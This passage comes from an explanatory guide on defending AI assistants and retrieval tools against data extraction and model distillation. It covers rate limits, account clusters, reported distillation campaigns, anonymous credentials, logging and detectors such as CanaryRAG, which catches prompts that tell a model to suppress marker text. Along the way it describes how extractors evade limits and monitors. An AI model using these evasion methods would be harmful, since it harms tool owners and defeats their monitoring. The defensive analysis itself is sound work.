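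The people affected live mostly where addresses are scarce. Organizations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks decades ago, before most people elsewhere were online. Giotsas and Fayed found heavy reliance on CGNAT in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, and African addresses also had the largest number of different browsers and devices behind each one. Mobile networks commonly use CGNAT too, so people whose only connection is a phone are more likely to hit a limit that others have used up. A public body with an international audience could shut out whole regions with a per-address quota without anyone at its head office noticing.

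An owner without Cloudflare's data can set the per-address limit high enough to stop only floods, perhaps 300 requests a minute, and enforce the daily quota on sessions or accounts. Loosening limits only for addresses that a classifier marks as CGNAT carries some risk. Most of the classifier's errors were VPN and proxy addresses that it mistook for CGNAT, and someone extracting data through one of these addresses would get the looser limit.

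### IPv6 ranges and home-connection proxies

IPv6, the newer kind of address, creates the opposite problem. An internet provider normally gives each home a range of addresses, commonly at least a /64, in which the first 64 of the 128 bits are fixed and the subscriber's devices can use any value for the rest. That makes about 18 billion billion addresses. A limit on single IPv6 addresses is worthless because a script can use a new one for every request.

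The owner should count each IPv6 /64 range as one address. Some providers give a customer a /56, which contains 256 of these ranges, or a /48, which contains 65,536, so a looser limit on the larger ranges is also worthwhile. Without that second limit, a customer with a /56 could ask 12,800 questions a day if each /64 were allowed 50.

Home-connection proxies, usually sold as "residential proxies", defeat address limits of either kind. The seller routes a customer's requests through the connections of ordinary households. Some households agreed to share their bandwidth in return for an app or a small payment, and others have an infected device. Blocking those homes would also block the people who live in them. Sellers generally charge by the amount of data. If a question and its answer take 20 kilobytes and the seller charges $5 a gigabyte, 100 exchanges cost one cent, and each can come from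 a different home.

### Account clusters

Requiring an account removes most of these problems, but a large one remains because one party can hold many accounts. A party with M accounts, each with a quota of q questions a day, can ask Mq questions a day. An account cluster is a set of accounts that one party runs so that each stays under its own limit.

To ask D questions in T days under a daily quota of q questions per account, the party needs M = D/(qT) accounts. If each account costs c to set up, the total cost is cD/(qT). The owner can raise this cost by lowering the quota or making accounts harder to get.

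Lower quotas and sign-up checks do little to protect a small collection. By the earlier estimate, copying half of the assistant's 1,000 documents takes roughly 670 questions. With a quota of 50 questions a day per account, an extractor could ask them all in one day using 14 accounts. Cutting the quota to five would raise that to 134 accounts, but an extractor willing to wait a month would need only five accounts. Even if sign-up checks made each account cost $20, those five would cost only $100.

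Distillation takes far more queries, so a quota makes it more expensive for the attacker. With the same quota of 50 exchanges a day per account, a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days needs 12,800 accounts. These would cost $12,800 at $1 each, or $256,000 at $20 each.

That example matches the largest campaign that an AI company has described in these terms. Freifeld (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, which covers a letter that Anthropic sent on 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leaders of the US Senate's banking committee. In the letter, Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. The figures that later circulated in the press come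 from this letter.

In February Anthropic had reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, which it attributed to three other Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In September OpenAI described a smaller campaign. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July and describes the aim as extracting the models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gives the company's figures of 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July.

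| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Average per account a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as reported by Anthropic | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 | not known |
| Alibaba, as reported by Anthropic | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 1,150 | about 26 |
| Two days of the campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |

The average account in the Alibaba case made 26 exchanges a day, which would have been within the assistant's daily quota of 50. A quota of ten would have lengthened the campaign from 45 days to 115, or forced the operators to find 64,000 accounts to finish in the same time. It would also have cut off many honest customers, because 26 exchanges a day is normal for someone who works with a chatbot.

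Individual quotas would have been even less effective against the campaign targeting OpenAI, where the limit for everyone would have had to be as low as one prompt a day to affect the average account. That estimate counts only prompts that fitted the extraction pattern, so the accounts may have sent others. Still, such quotas do little to stop an extractor who can spread requests this thinly. The number of suspicious users also grew quickly, reaching 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

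Anthropic attributes more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and says the company used hundreds of accounts. Even with 999 accounts, each averaged over 3,400 exchanges, five times the average for the three campaigns together. Anthropic doesn't give the campaigns' durations, so outsiders can't calculate daily rates from these totals. A limit on each account's monthly total might have caught Moonshot's accounts and missed most of the other campaigns' accounts.

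The targeted companies supplied all of these figures and attributions. Anthropic says it traced accounts through their network addresses, technical details of their requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for its claim that people working on behalf of Moonshot ran a "core cluster" of the activity, and OpenAI is unsure whether all the activity was connected. Who ran the accounts matters a great deal to governments, but the number of accounts and how little each one did are more useful to someone setting limits, and the companies are in a good position to know both.

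### How extractors get so many accounts

An AI laboratory can use 25,000 accounts without registering them itself. According to Anthropic, which doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, the laboratories bought access from proxy services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, so the accounts looked more ordinary, and replaced any account that Anthropic banned.

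When access is resold, an account no longer corresponds to one person. Resellers spread one extractor's requests over thousands of accounts and also send many people's requests through the same account. Some of those people may be honest users who only wanted cheaper access or who live where the provider doesn't sell.

Sharing also happens on a smaller scale. If a subscription allows 50 questions a day and an ordinary subscriber asks ten, five colleagues can share one login without exceeding the limit. The provider loses four subscriptions, and a limit meant for one person covers a whole team. Counting simultaneous requests helps, since five people at work will often want answers at the same time.

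Legitimate intermediaries cause a milder version of the problem. If another organization built its own advice service on top of the assistant, thousands of people might use it through one API key. The assistant's owner could require a code for each end user and apply a quota to each code. But a dishonest intermediary can make up extra codes, so the key also needs its own limit.

### One limit for a group of accounts

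Since a cluster multiplies the quota by the number of accounts, an owner can respond by giving linked accounts a shared quota:

1. The owner chooses which details link two accounts, such as the same payment card, phone number or employer.
2. The software puts linked accounts in one group. If A shares a card with B, and B shares a phone number with C, all three belong together.
3. Each group gets its own counter. The software admits a request only if both the account and the group have quota left.

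Suppose each account may ask 50 questions a day, and each group of accounts sharing a payment card may ask 500. Without the group limit, a cluster of 25,000 accounts could ask 1.25 million questions a day. If those accounts used only 100 payment cards, the group limit would cut that to 50,000 a day, and the 28.8 million exchanges would take 576 days.

Anthropic found such links among DeepSeek's accounts, which shared payment methods and showed identical patterns and coordinated timing. Linking accounts by behavior is less certain and requires good logs. Linking them by card or phone number is straightforward, but an extractor who learns of the rule can buy more cards. The extractor's total allowance is then 500 times the number of cards, so the protection depends on how much it costs to get the cheapest detail that keeps an account out of a group.

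Weak links can also join unrelated people. If the owner treated a shared network address as a link, every student at a university might end up in one group, and a class of 30 would share 500 questions with thousands of strangers. Because the second step chains links together, one mistaken link can merge two large groups. An owner can avoid most of these problems by grouping accounts only on details that a person has to pay for or prove, and by giving known organizations a larger group quota.

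Group counting works especially well when the software counts distinct documents. It already keeps a list of the documents each account has drawn on, so it can combine the lists to find what the whole group has received. Five accounts that each reached a different 100 documents have half of the assistant's collection between them, although each account's own total is only 10 percent.

### The US agencies' advisory

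In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on large distillation campaigns. They accused six companies of extracting billions of text tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Anthropic had already named four of these companies, and the other two are StepFun and Z.AI.

The agencies describe several ways around limits on individual users. The companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They also use resellers known as "transfer stations" and third-party services that automatically remove details that could identify a customer to the provider. If a provider blocks one route, software switches the traffic to another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that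 StepFun used pools of employees' accounts and spread sessions evenly across them, and that clusters of accounts often had similar registration and payment details.

The advisory recommends better detection, subtle changes to the answers that suspected distillers receive, and information sharing between companies. Two of the signals it recommends that providers watch are directly relevant to deciding whose use to count.

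One signal is the share of its allowance that an account uses. A person with a quota of 50 questions a day will leave most of it unused at weekends and on holidays. An account that asks 50 every day for a month probably has a script or several people behind it. The other signal is a new account that goes straight to its maximum.

An owner can build the second signal into the limit by allowing new accounts fewer questions. If the assistant gave each account five questions a day for its first month and 50 after that, a cluster of new accounts would get a tenth of the questions it gets now. The extractor could let accounts age or buy old ones, but either would take time or money. The lower limit would also affect a student who finds the assistant the night before a deadline, so the owner would need a quick way to grant exceptions.

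Sharing information is the only one of the three that addresses clusters spread over several providers. If 25,000 accounts divide their requests evenly among five companies, each company sees a fifth of the activity. SecureWorld points out that rival laboratories have no established way to share information at the level the advisory calls for, and that the agencies don't say who should organize the sharing or what legal protection participants would have. Some sharing already happens. OpenAI told the Frontier Model Forum about the July campaign, and Anthropic says it passes technical details to other laboratories and cloud companies.

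The advisory has weaknesses as evidence. It asserts that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development, which is a much stronger claim than that they used distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as lacking factual and legal grounds. It also warns that heavy business use can produce some of the same signals, so volume alone doesn't prove abuse. For example, a company that runs an agent all night for legitimate reasons will have high use relative to its subscription.

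### Checking identity

Ensuring that each account belongs to a different real person would solve the cluster problem almost completely. Providers have been moving in that direction. OpenAI improved its sign-up controls after the July campaign. Anthropic strengthened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. Many honest heavy users rely on these accounts, so the people with the best reasons for high limits now face more checks.

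Anthropic also asks some Claude users for a physical, government-issued identity document. *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, an analysis by the research and advisory company Forrester, explains that an outside firm, Persona, carries out the checks and that Anthropic controls the data. Users can try again if their photo is blurred or their document has expired, and they can appeal if Anthropic disables their account. Anthropic says it requires the check "for a few use cases" but doesn't specify them.

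Requiring identity documents makes accounts more expensive, but an extractor can still build a cluster by paying people to lend their identities. At $50 a person, 25,000 accounts would cost $1.25 million. The five accounts needed to copy half of the assistant's collection in a month would cost $250.

Forrester lists easier and more accurate tracking of each user among the benefits of identity checks, but for visitors this may be the main objection. People ask a public assistant about debts, illnesses, immigration and trouble at work. A database linking those questions to passport names would be more sensitive than most of the documents the owner set out to protect, and a leak or a court order could expose it. Some people also have no suitable identity document. Forrester expects some users to move to competitors or run their own models, and considers strong identity checks unnecessary for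 simple questions. People who need guidance from a public body, however, can't go to a competitor for it.

An owner who does need a check can keep less data. To enforce one account per document, the service only needs to recognize numbers it has already accepted. It can store a keyed hash, a fixed code calculated from the number using a secret key, and delete the number and the photo. A hash without a key would give poor protection, because a nine-digit document number has only a billion possible values and a computer can hash them all in minutes to find the match.

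Other institutions can also vouch for people. Many universities' login systems can send an outside service a code that stays the same for one student but differs between services. The assistant could then give each student a quota without learning any names. The university still knows which services each student logged in to, and people who aren't at a university need another way to be verified.

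### Limits without identification

Cryptographers have a more thorough solution, the anonymous credential, which lets a visitor prove that they may ask another question today without revealing who they are or which earlier questions were theirs. An issuer checks the visitor once and hands out the credential, and the service later checks only the credential. The issuer and the service can even be the same organization.

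#### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass gives each visitor a supply of single-use passes. One version relies on a blind signature, with which the issuer signs a number without learning what it is. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. They have the property that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e gives back the original, as long as each result is replaced by its remainder after division by n. A toy example with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7 shows the steps:

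1. The visitor's browser picks a random serial number and converts it to a number m. Here m is 5.
2. The browser picks a second random number, r = 2, and uses it to disguise m. It sends the issuer m × r^e = 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
3. The issuer checks that this visitor is entitled to a pass and hasn't already received today's 50. It signs the 7 by raising it to the power d, which gives 28, and sends that back.
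4. The browser divides 28 by r and gets 14, which is the issuer's signature on 5.
5. When the visitor asks a question, the browser sends the serial number and the 14. The service checks that 14 to the power e gives 5, and that nobody has used the serial number before.

The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and the service sees only 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they can't connect the two pairs, because with a different r the same 7 could have disguised a different m. In practice n has more than 600 digits, so nobody can work out d from the published numbers.

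A visitor who receives 50 passes a day could save them for a month and spend 1,500 at once, so the issuer has to change its key regularly and let old passes expire. Each change gives the issuer a chance to secretly use a different key for each visitor, which would let it recognize everyone's passes. Browsers therefore need a way to check that they all received the same key.

#### Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials

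Fetching and signing 50 passes per visitor every day is wasteful. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) replace them with one credential that a visitor can use up to a fixed number of times in each period:

1. The visitor's browser creates a random secret, and the issuer certifies it without learning it.
2. For each question, the browser picks a number from 1 to 50 that it hasn't used today. It combines the secret, the date and that number into a tag that looks random.
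3. The browser sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that the browser made the tag from a certified secret and an allowed number, and reveals nothing else.
4. The service checks the proof and refuses any tag it has already received that day.

Using the same number twice in a day produces the same tag, and numbers above 50 aren't allowed, so the visitor can't ask a 51st question that day. The next day's date gives 50 new tags from the same credential. Checking an ARC proof requires the issuer's secret key, so the design is most convenient when one organization both issues the credentials and runs the tool.

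#### Rate-limiting nullifiers

Rate-limiting nullifiers (RLN) let people exceed the limit but expose those who do. Each member has a secret number and puts a coded version of it on a shared list, often together with a deposit. The secret and the current period determine a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret. With every message, the member sends one point on the line, set by the message's content, and a zero-knowledge proof that the point is correct and the member is on the list.

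Nobody can tell from one point where the line crosses the axis, since infinitely many lines pass through it, but two points determine the line. If a member sends two different messages in one period and reveals the points (2, 13) and (5, 22), the slope is (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3, and the line crosses the axis at 13 − 2 × 3 = 7. Anyone can then calculate that the secret is 7, remove the member from the list and claim the deposit. Real systems do the same arithmetic with very large numbers and remainders. To allow 50 messages a day, the system gives each member 50 lines a day, and each message carries a code that shows when two points belong to the same line.

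#### What the issuer still has to check

None of these methods determines who deserves a credential. If the issuer hands one to every email address, a party with 25,000 addresses gets 25,000 credentials and Mq questions a day, as before. The issuer still has to check a card, a phone, a device, a deposit or an identity document. The cryptography keeps that check separate from the questions, so a visitor can show the issuer a passport without attaching their name to what they ask.

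It also prevents the service from telling which questions came from the same person, so the service can't count the distinct documents each visitor has received, combine the totals of linked accounts, or look for a sequence of questions that covers the collection. This matters little to an owner who wants to limit cost and overload, but an owner of private documents loses the most direct measure of copying.

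The credential also does not hide other identifying information. If the browser sends it from the visitor's home IP address along with a cookie, the service can use the address and cookie to link the visitor's questions. A visitor who mentions their name or employer in a question gives up their anonymity even if the credential's cryptography is sound.

Privacy Pass is the most developed of the three. The IETF published its core specifications in June 2024. Apple's devices have used the approach since 2022 under the name Private Access Tokens, mainly to spare people the puzzles that websites use to tell humans from bots. Apple vouches for the device, a separate company signs the pass, and the website's operator learns only that the pass is valid. An abuser then needs more devices, rather than more email addresses, to get around a limit. ARC was still an IETF draft at the start of 2026. RLN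 is used mostly in projects around the Ethereum blockchain. A small public body could adopt basic Privacy Pass with existing software but would need specialist help to run either of the others.

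## Keeping logs and spotting extraction in them

Suppose five accounts each ask the assistant 25 questions a day, half of their quota. No limit stops them, but in six days they ask 750 questions in total, enough by the earlier estimate to copy half of the 1,000 documents. A rate limiter that keeps one counter per account does not detect this, but an owner who also logs which documents each account received can combine the lists and see how much the five accounts have collected together.

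Logs also show how much people normally ask, which the owner has to know before choosing a limit. After an incident, the owner can use the logs to work out what an extractor received, which can be a legal duty if the documents contain personal details. EU law normally gives an owner 72 hours after discovering a personal data breach to notify the regulator, and the notice should estimate how many records the breach affected.

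### What to record

A read-only tool needs one short record per request, including the requests it refuses.

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Arrival and finish times | When did the activity start, and do several accounts work in step? |
| Pseudonymous user and group | Whose total does this request belong to? |
| Route (web page, API or other) | Did someone split their use to get around a limit? |
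| Text tokens read and written, and cost | What did this user cost, and how much do ordinary users need? |
| Documents drawn on, and the collection's version | What has this user received? |
| Template code | Are many accounts sending the same prompt with small changes? |
| Limit decision | Which limit refused the request, or how much quota was left? |

A record for the assistant might look like this:

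```
start      2026-12-01 10:14:07.310
end        2026-12-01 10:14:11.450
user       u-7f3a91     group  g-0412     route  api
tokens     5,012 read   940 written       cost   $0.019
documents  114, 309, 872   (collection of 28 November)
template   a91c44
decision   admitted, 12 of 50 left today
```

At about 300 bytes a record, logging 10,000 requests a day takes up 1.1 gigabytes a year, so storage is rarely a reason to leave a field out.

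Each log record contains a template code instead of the question itself. To make the code, the software removes names and numbers from the question and calculates a keyed hash of the rest. Questions that differ only in names and numbers therefore get the same code, but a paraphrase gets a different one.

The list of documents gives only an upper limit on what a user took. For a closer estimate, the owner can also store a score for how much of the answer's wording came from the documents.

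### Signals of extraction

The owner of a retrieval tool should track how many distinct documents each account or group has retrieved and how fast that number grows. If a student asks 200 questions about pensions and gets 600 results from only 30 different documents, 5 percent of the results are new to that student. If someone's questions retrieved documents at random, about 450 of the 600 results, or 75 percent, would be new.

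Real extractors fall between these figures. In the RAGCrawler experiment on consumer health articles, 25 percent of the documents retrieved by the first 200 questions were new. The share of new documents falls as the extractor's copy grows, so an extractor who has nearly finished can have a share as low as a student's. A librarian checking the collection can also have a high share.

Repeated templates are a better signal for distillation, where there may be no documents to count. Anthropic published an approximation of one such template, which told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. A single prompt like this is harmless, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), more than 3,500 accounts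 used a single fixed prompt in a campaign that Anthropic reported in September, which is how the company linked them.

Accounts that change their activity in the same way at the same time are also worth investigating. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the operators moved nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours.

The timing of requests can connect accounts even if their questions have nothing in common. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before it sends another question through a different account. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and whenever one becomes idle, another soon starts. If each copy is busy 80 percent of the time, the variance of the number of requests in progress is about a fifth of what 40 independent people with the same average load would produce.

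Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses such patterns to extend a list of suspects. The method needs the account, arrival time and finish time from the log. In a live test with 742 accounts, it started from a fifth of a group's accounts and ranked all the others after 20 minutes of traffic. A random member of the group ranked above a random outsider 92 to 100 percent of the time for four ways of sharing out the work, and 64 to 81 percent of the time for the others (chance would be 50 percent).

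In the records of a real model-hosting service, Khilar also found two groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, whose members had sent almost identical numbers of requests. An owner can find such groups without special software by sorting accounts by monthly total. Matching totals show only that one program probably runs all the accounts. In the live test, one group represented a legitimate company that divided its work among ten accounts, and the method ranked those accounts almost perfectly.

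Shared payment details link accounts more reliably, as they did in DeepSeek's campaign. The card details belong in the billing system, and the log only has to include a code for each group of accounts that share them.

Several signals together are stronger evidence of extraction than any one alone. A class assignment explains why 30 accounts send the same prompt on the same day, but not why they all use one payment card and have received 500 documents.

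### Comparing new traffic with normal traffic

An owner can look for these signals only after deciding what extraction looks like. A more general detector compares a window of recent questions with normal questions from the past and raises an alarm if the mix has changed too much. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, published one in June that works in four steps:

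1. The software turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. It draws 1,000 pairs of batches from past normal questions and measures how much the two batches in each pair differ. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these differences.
3. It compares a window of 1,500 new questions with 20 batches of normal ones and averages the results.
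4. It raises an alarm if the average is above the threshold.

Maximum mean discrepancy measures how much two batches of questions differ. It adds the average similarity within the first batch to the average similarity within the second, then subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If normal questions have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another and the new batch is also normal, the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. If the new questions have an average similarity of 0.50 to one another but only 0.32 to the normal ones, the result is 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.16.

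A 95th-percentile threshold should produce false alarms on about 5 percent of normal windows, and with a single comparison per window the rate was 5.3 percent. Averaging several comparisons removes much of the random variation, and averaging 20 per window lowered the rate to 0.3 percent.

Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 pairs of extraction queries and normal queries, covering four kinds of extraction. They also mixed the two to simulate an extractor hidden among other users.

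| Share of the window that is extraction | Windows that raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The window has to be long if extraction is a small part of the traffic. On five of the pairs, with extraction at 10 percent of the traffic, the detector caught 93.6 percent of 1,500-question windows but only 4.8 percent of 100-question windows. When at least half of the window was extraction, short windows worked nearly as well as long ones. The assistant's owner could therefore check each account's latest 100 questions as well as the latest 1,500 from everyone. Collecting 1,500 questions from one account would take a month at 50 a day, and by then the extractor could have copied much more than half of the documents.

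In one test, extractors who chose questions to resemble normal traffic lowered detection in the 5 percent windows from 84 to 70 percent, but their copied model's accuracy also fell from 76 to 67 percent.

Most of the tests were easier than detecting extraction on a real service would be. Only one of the four kinds used chatbot users' questions as the normal traffic. The other normal queries came from research datasets such as film reviews and news articles, and in eight of the pairs the extraction queries came from Wikipedia text. Real traffic is more varied and changes from week to week. Khilar ran the same kind of test on 24 weeks of real chatbot logs, with a threshold meant to give 1 percent false alarms, and the test raised false alarms in 11.6 percent of normal windows. It caught 60 percent of the simulated campaigns with mathematics problems and 32 percent of those with coding problems.

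The results may not carry over to document extraction either, since Wang and colleagues' detectors missed nearly all of the ordinary-looking questions when set to a low false-positive rate.

The detector also depends on a history free of extraction traffic. When 5 percent of the supposedly normal questions came from an extractor, the share of normal windows falsely flagged rose to 62.7 percent. An owner who updates the history every week should keep an older, checked copy and compare new traffic with both.

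### PRADA and SEAT

PRADA (2019) and SEAT (2021) are earlier detectors designed for image classifiers, models that label pictures. PRADA measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier one by the same user. Its designers assumed that an honest user's distances follow a bell curve and that an extractor's artificial images distort that curve. SEAT counts pairs of very similar queries in each account, because extractors of image models often make new queries by slightly altering old ones.

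PRADA and SEAT both did well on images. PRADA detected every attack without a false alarm in its main results, and SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of honest accounts. Liu, Guo and Dong then applied the original methods to text, where an alarm from either one was almost no help in telling extractors from honest users. PRADA flagged 49.0 percent of extractors and 51.6 percent of honest users, while SEAT flagged 15.0 percent of extractors and 14.3 percent of honest users.

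The distances between honest users' questions don't follow the regular pattern that PRADA relies on, and text extractors don't have to send near-copies of earlier queries. Their questions can be more alike or more varied than normal ones. When Liu, Guo and Dong adapted SEAT to text and set it to flag deviations in either direction, it caught every window that consisted entirely of extraction, but it also flagged 13.6 percent of normal windows. An owner who buys a detector should therefore ask for test results on text from a service like their own.

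### Marker text as a tripwire

A retrieval tool can also detect copying by adding a marker, a random string, to the passages it retrieves. A normal answer shouldn't include the marker, so if it appears in the output, the model is probably copying its source, and the software can stop the answer before the user sees the marker.

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* develops this idea into a defence called CanaryRAG. Because an extractor could tell the model to leave the markers out, CanaryRAG runs each question a second time, hidden from the user, with an added instruction to print them. It also raises an alarm if too few markers appear in this second answer, because something in the question has probably suppressed them.

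The team tested CanaryRAG on three tools with 500 passages each, against two methods for extracting the text itself, and allowed up to 1,500 attempts. The methods recovered 49.6 to 97.4 percent of the passages without a defence and 0.2 to 8.8 percent with CanaryRAG, an average reduction of about 96 percent. The extractor could continue after each alarm, so an owner who blocked the account would lose less.

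CanaryRAG detected 99.2 percent of ordinary extraction attempts and 94 to 96 percent of attempts designed to evade it. Without the second run, it detected only 23 to 52 percent of the evasive attempts. CanaryRAG raised false alarms on 0.08 to 0.15 percent of legitimate questions and barely changed the quality of the answers or the waiting time. But it needs about 1.9 times as much computation, which could raise the assistant's cost from two cents to nearly four cents per answer.

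Markers catch only close copying, so they work well alongside document totals, which also cover paraphrased answers. The CanaryRAG paper advises against putting highly confidential material in any retrieval tool.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a public service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. That produces 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 is correct. Reviewing every alarm for three minutes would take about 54 hours.

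When abuse is rare, the false-positive rate matters more than the detection rate. Catching all 100 malicious requests would add ten true alarms and leave the 1,000 false ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent would reduce the false alarms to about 100, and nearly half of all alarms would then be correct.

According to Khilar, Anthropic says its classifiers ban tens of thousands of distillation accounts, with a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that rate is the share of honest accounts wrongly banned, a service with ten million honest accounts could still ban up to 10,000 of them.

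#### Judging accounts

Judging whole accounts instead of single requests greatly reduces the problem. Suppose the million requests come from 20,000 accounts that send 50 each, and two of these accounts send all 100 malicious requests. On average, an honest account will have 0.05 flags and a malicious one will have 45. If the detector's errors are independent and the owner reviews only accounts with at least five flags, a given honest account has less than a one in 100 million chance of being reviewed.

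Flags on the same account usually aren't independent. A lawyer who always asks for the exact wording of a regulation may set off the same rule every time and collect 50 flags in a day. The tool's owner should therefore count how many known honest accounts exceed a flag threshold before relying on it.

Counting flags by account also fails if the extractor spreads the requests across many accounts. If the 100 malicious requests came from 100 accounts, each would have at most one flag, and so would nearly 1,000 honest accounts.

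#### Judging groups over several weeks

Khilar's study of query monitoring deals with campaigns that spread their requests in this way. It adds 50 simulated extraction accounts, each sending a normal number of questions, to WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Every week, the detector compares each account's topics with the previous month's normal traffic. It then looks for a group of accounts that differ from it in the same direction, and compares that group with the most unusual groups of honest users in past weeks.

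Khilar fixed the design and then tested it on 17 later weeks. The best version caught a campaign of mathematics problems every week and raised false alarms in 1.9 percent of normal windows. It caught the same campaign 57 percent of the time when half the questions were ordinary. In the earlier weeks used for development, detectors that judged each account separately caught almost nothing.

The chance of a false alarm grows with repeated testing, though. If it is 1.8 percent each week, the chance of at least one in 16 weeks is 1 − 0.982^16, or 25 percent. Waiting for stronger evidence avoids this but gives the extractor more time. With another version of the detector, a stricter rule that kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1 percent delayed the alarm from week one to week three.

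Extraction accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts in these tests, a far larger share than on a large service. When the share was 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no detector that caught much extraction while keeping false alarms low. Groups of honest accounts can also look like extraction. When several accounts ran a standard mathematics test on the model, as a customer comparing products might, an earlier version of the detector raised an alarm about as often as it did for extraction.

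Extraction accounts are easier to find once the owner has identified part of a campaign by other means. Given 30 percent of a campaign's extraction accounts and the campaign's size, the method recovered 96 to 100 percent of all the extraction accounts.

A simpler method can be enough for a small public tool. Each week, its owner could review the 20 accounts or groups that have received the most distinct documents. The list is always the same length, so false alarms can't overwhelm the reviewer, and a slow extractor will eventually reach the top.

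### What logs cost the users

Logs raise the same privacy problem as identity checks, because people ask AI tools about private matters. Liu, Guo and Dong warn that monitoring raises privacy concerns unless the owner minimizes the data, controls access to it and limits how long it is kept.

Most of the signals don't require logging the text of the questions. Document totals need a list of documents, template detection needs a hash, and timing needs two timestamps. A detector like the June one needs embeddings, but the software can calculate them when a question arrives and delete them after the comparison. Embeddings need as much protection as the text, because someone can often reconstruct much of a short question from its embedding. The list of documents can also be sensitive, since three guides on bankruptcy reveal a lot about the person who received them.

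Pseudonyms in a log hide people's identities from a casual reader, but a determined reader can still identify some of them. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one user from her searches.

#### Law and official guidance

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a log whenever the owner can connect its records to people, and a pseudonym doesn't change that while the owner holds the key. The owner may collect only the data the purpose requires, must secure it and tell users about it, and must delete it when the purpose no longer applies. Network security counts as a reason to process personal data, but only as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The regulation gives extra protection to data about health, religion and political opinions,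 which people often mention when they ask for advice.

The GDPR sets no specific limit on how long an owner may keep a log, and official advice varies with the purpose. In 2021 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, recommended keeping logs of access to personal data for six months to a year in most cases. The same year, the US government told its agencies to keep most security logs searchable for 12 months and archived for another 18. That longer period suits investigations of break-ins to government networks, but it would be hard to justify for a record of what members of the public asked about their debts.

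#### Chat logs in court

A court can demand a tool's logs even if its owner has promised users privacy. The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI over copyright, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how it used their articles. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order applied until September. In November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymized logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

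OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the news organizations and produce only those. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his view that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the logs' relevance. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she relied on: a sample of 20 million from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties may use the material.

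In July 2026 the news organizations asked the court to sanction OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse the company of deleting conversation logs and hiding its ability to search them. They also allege that OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million anonymized conversations for its own use, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. In early November the case was still awaiting a ruling on whether it can be decided without a trial, Rijo (2026) writes in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

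Routine deletion of logs has to be in place before a dispute begins, because courts can punish an owner who destroys evidence afterward. The owner also needs a way to suspend deletion for records that a court requires. If the assistant never stores the text of questions, its owner has none to hand over.

#### Retention and access

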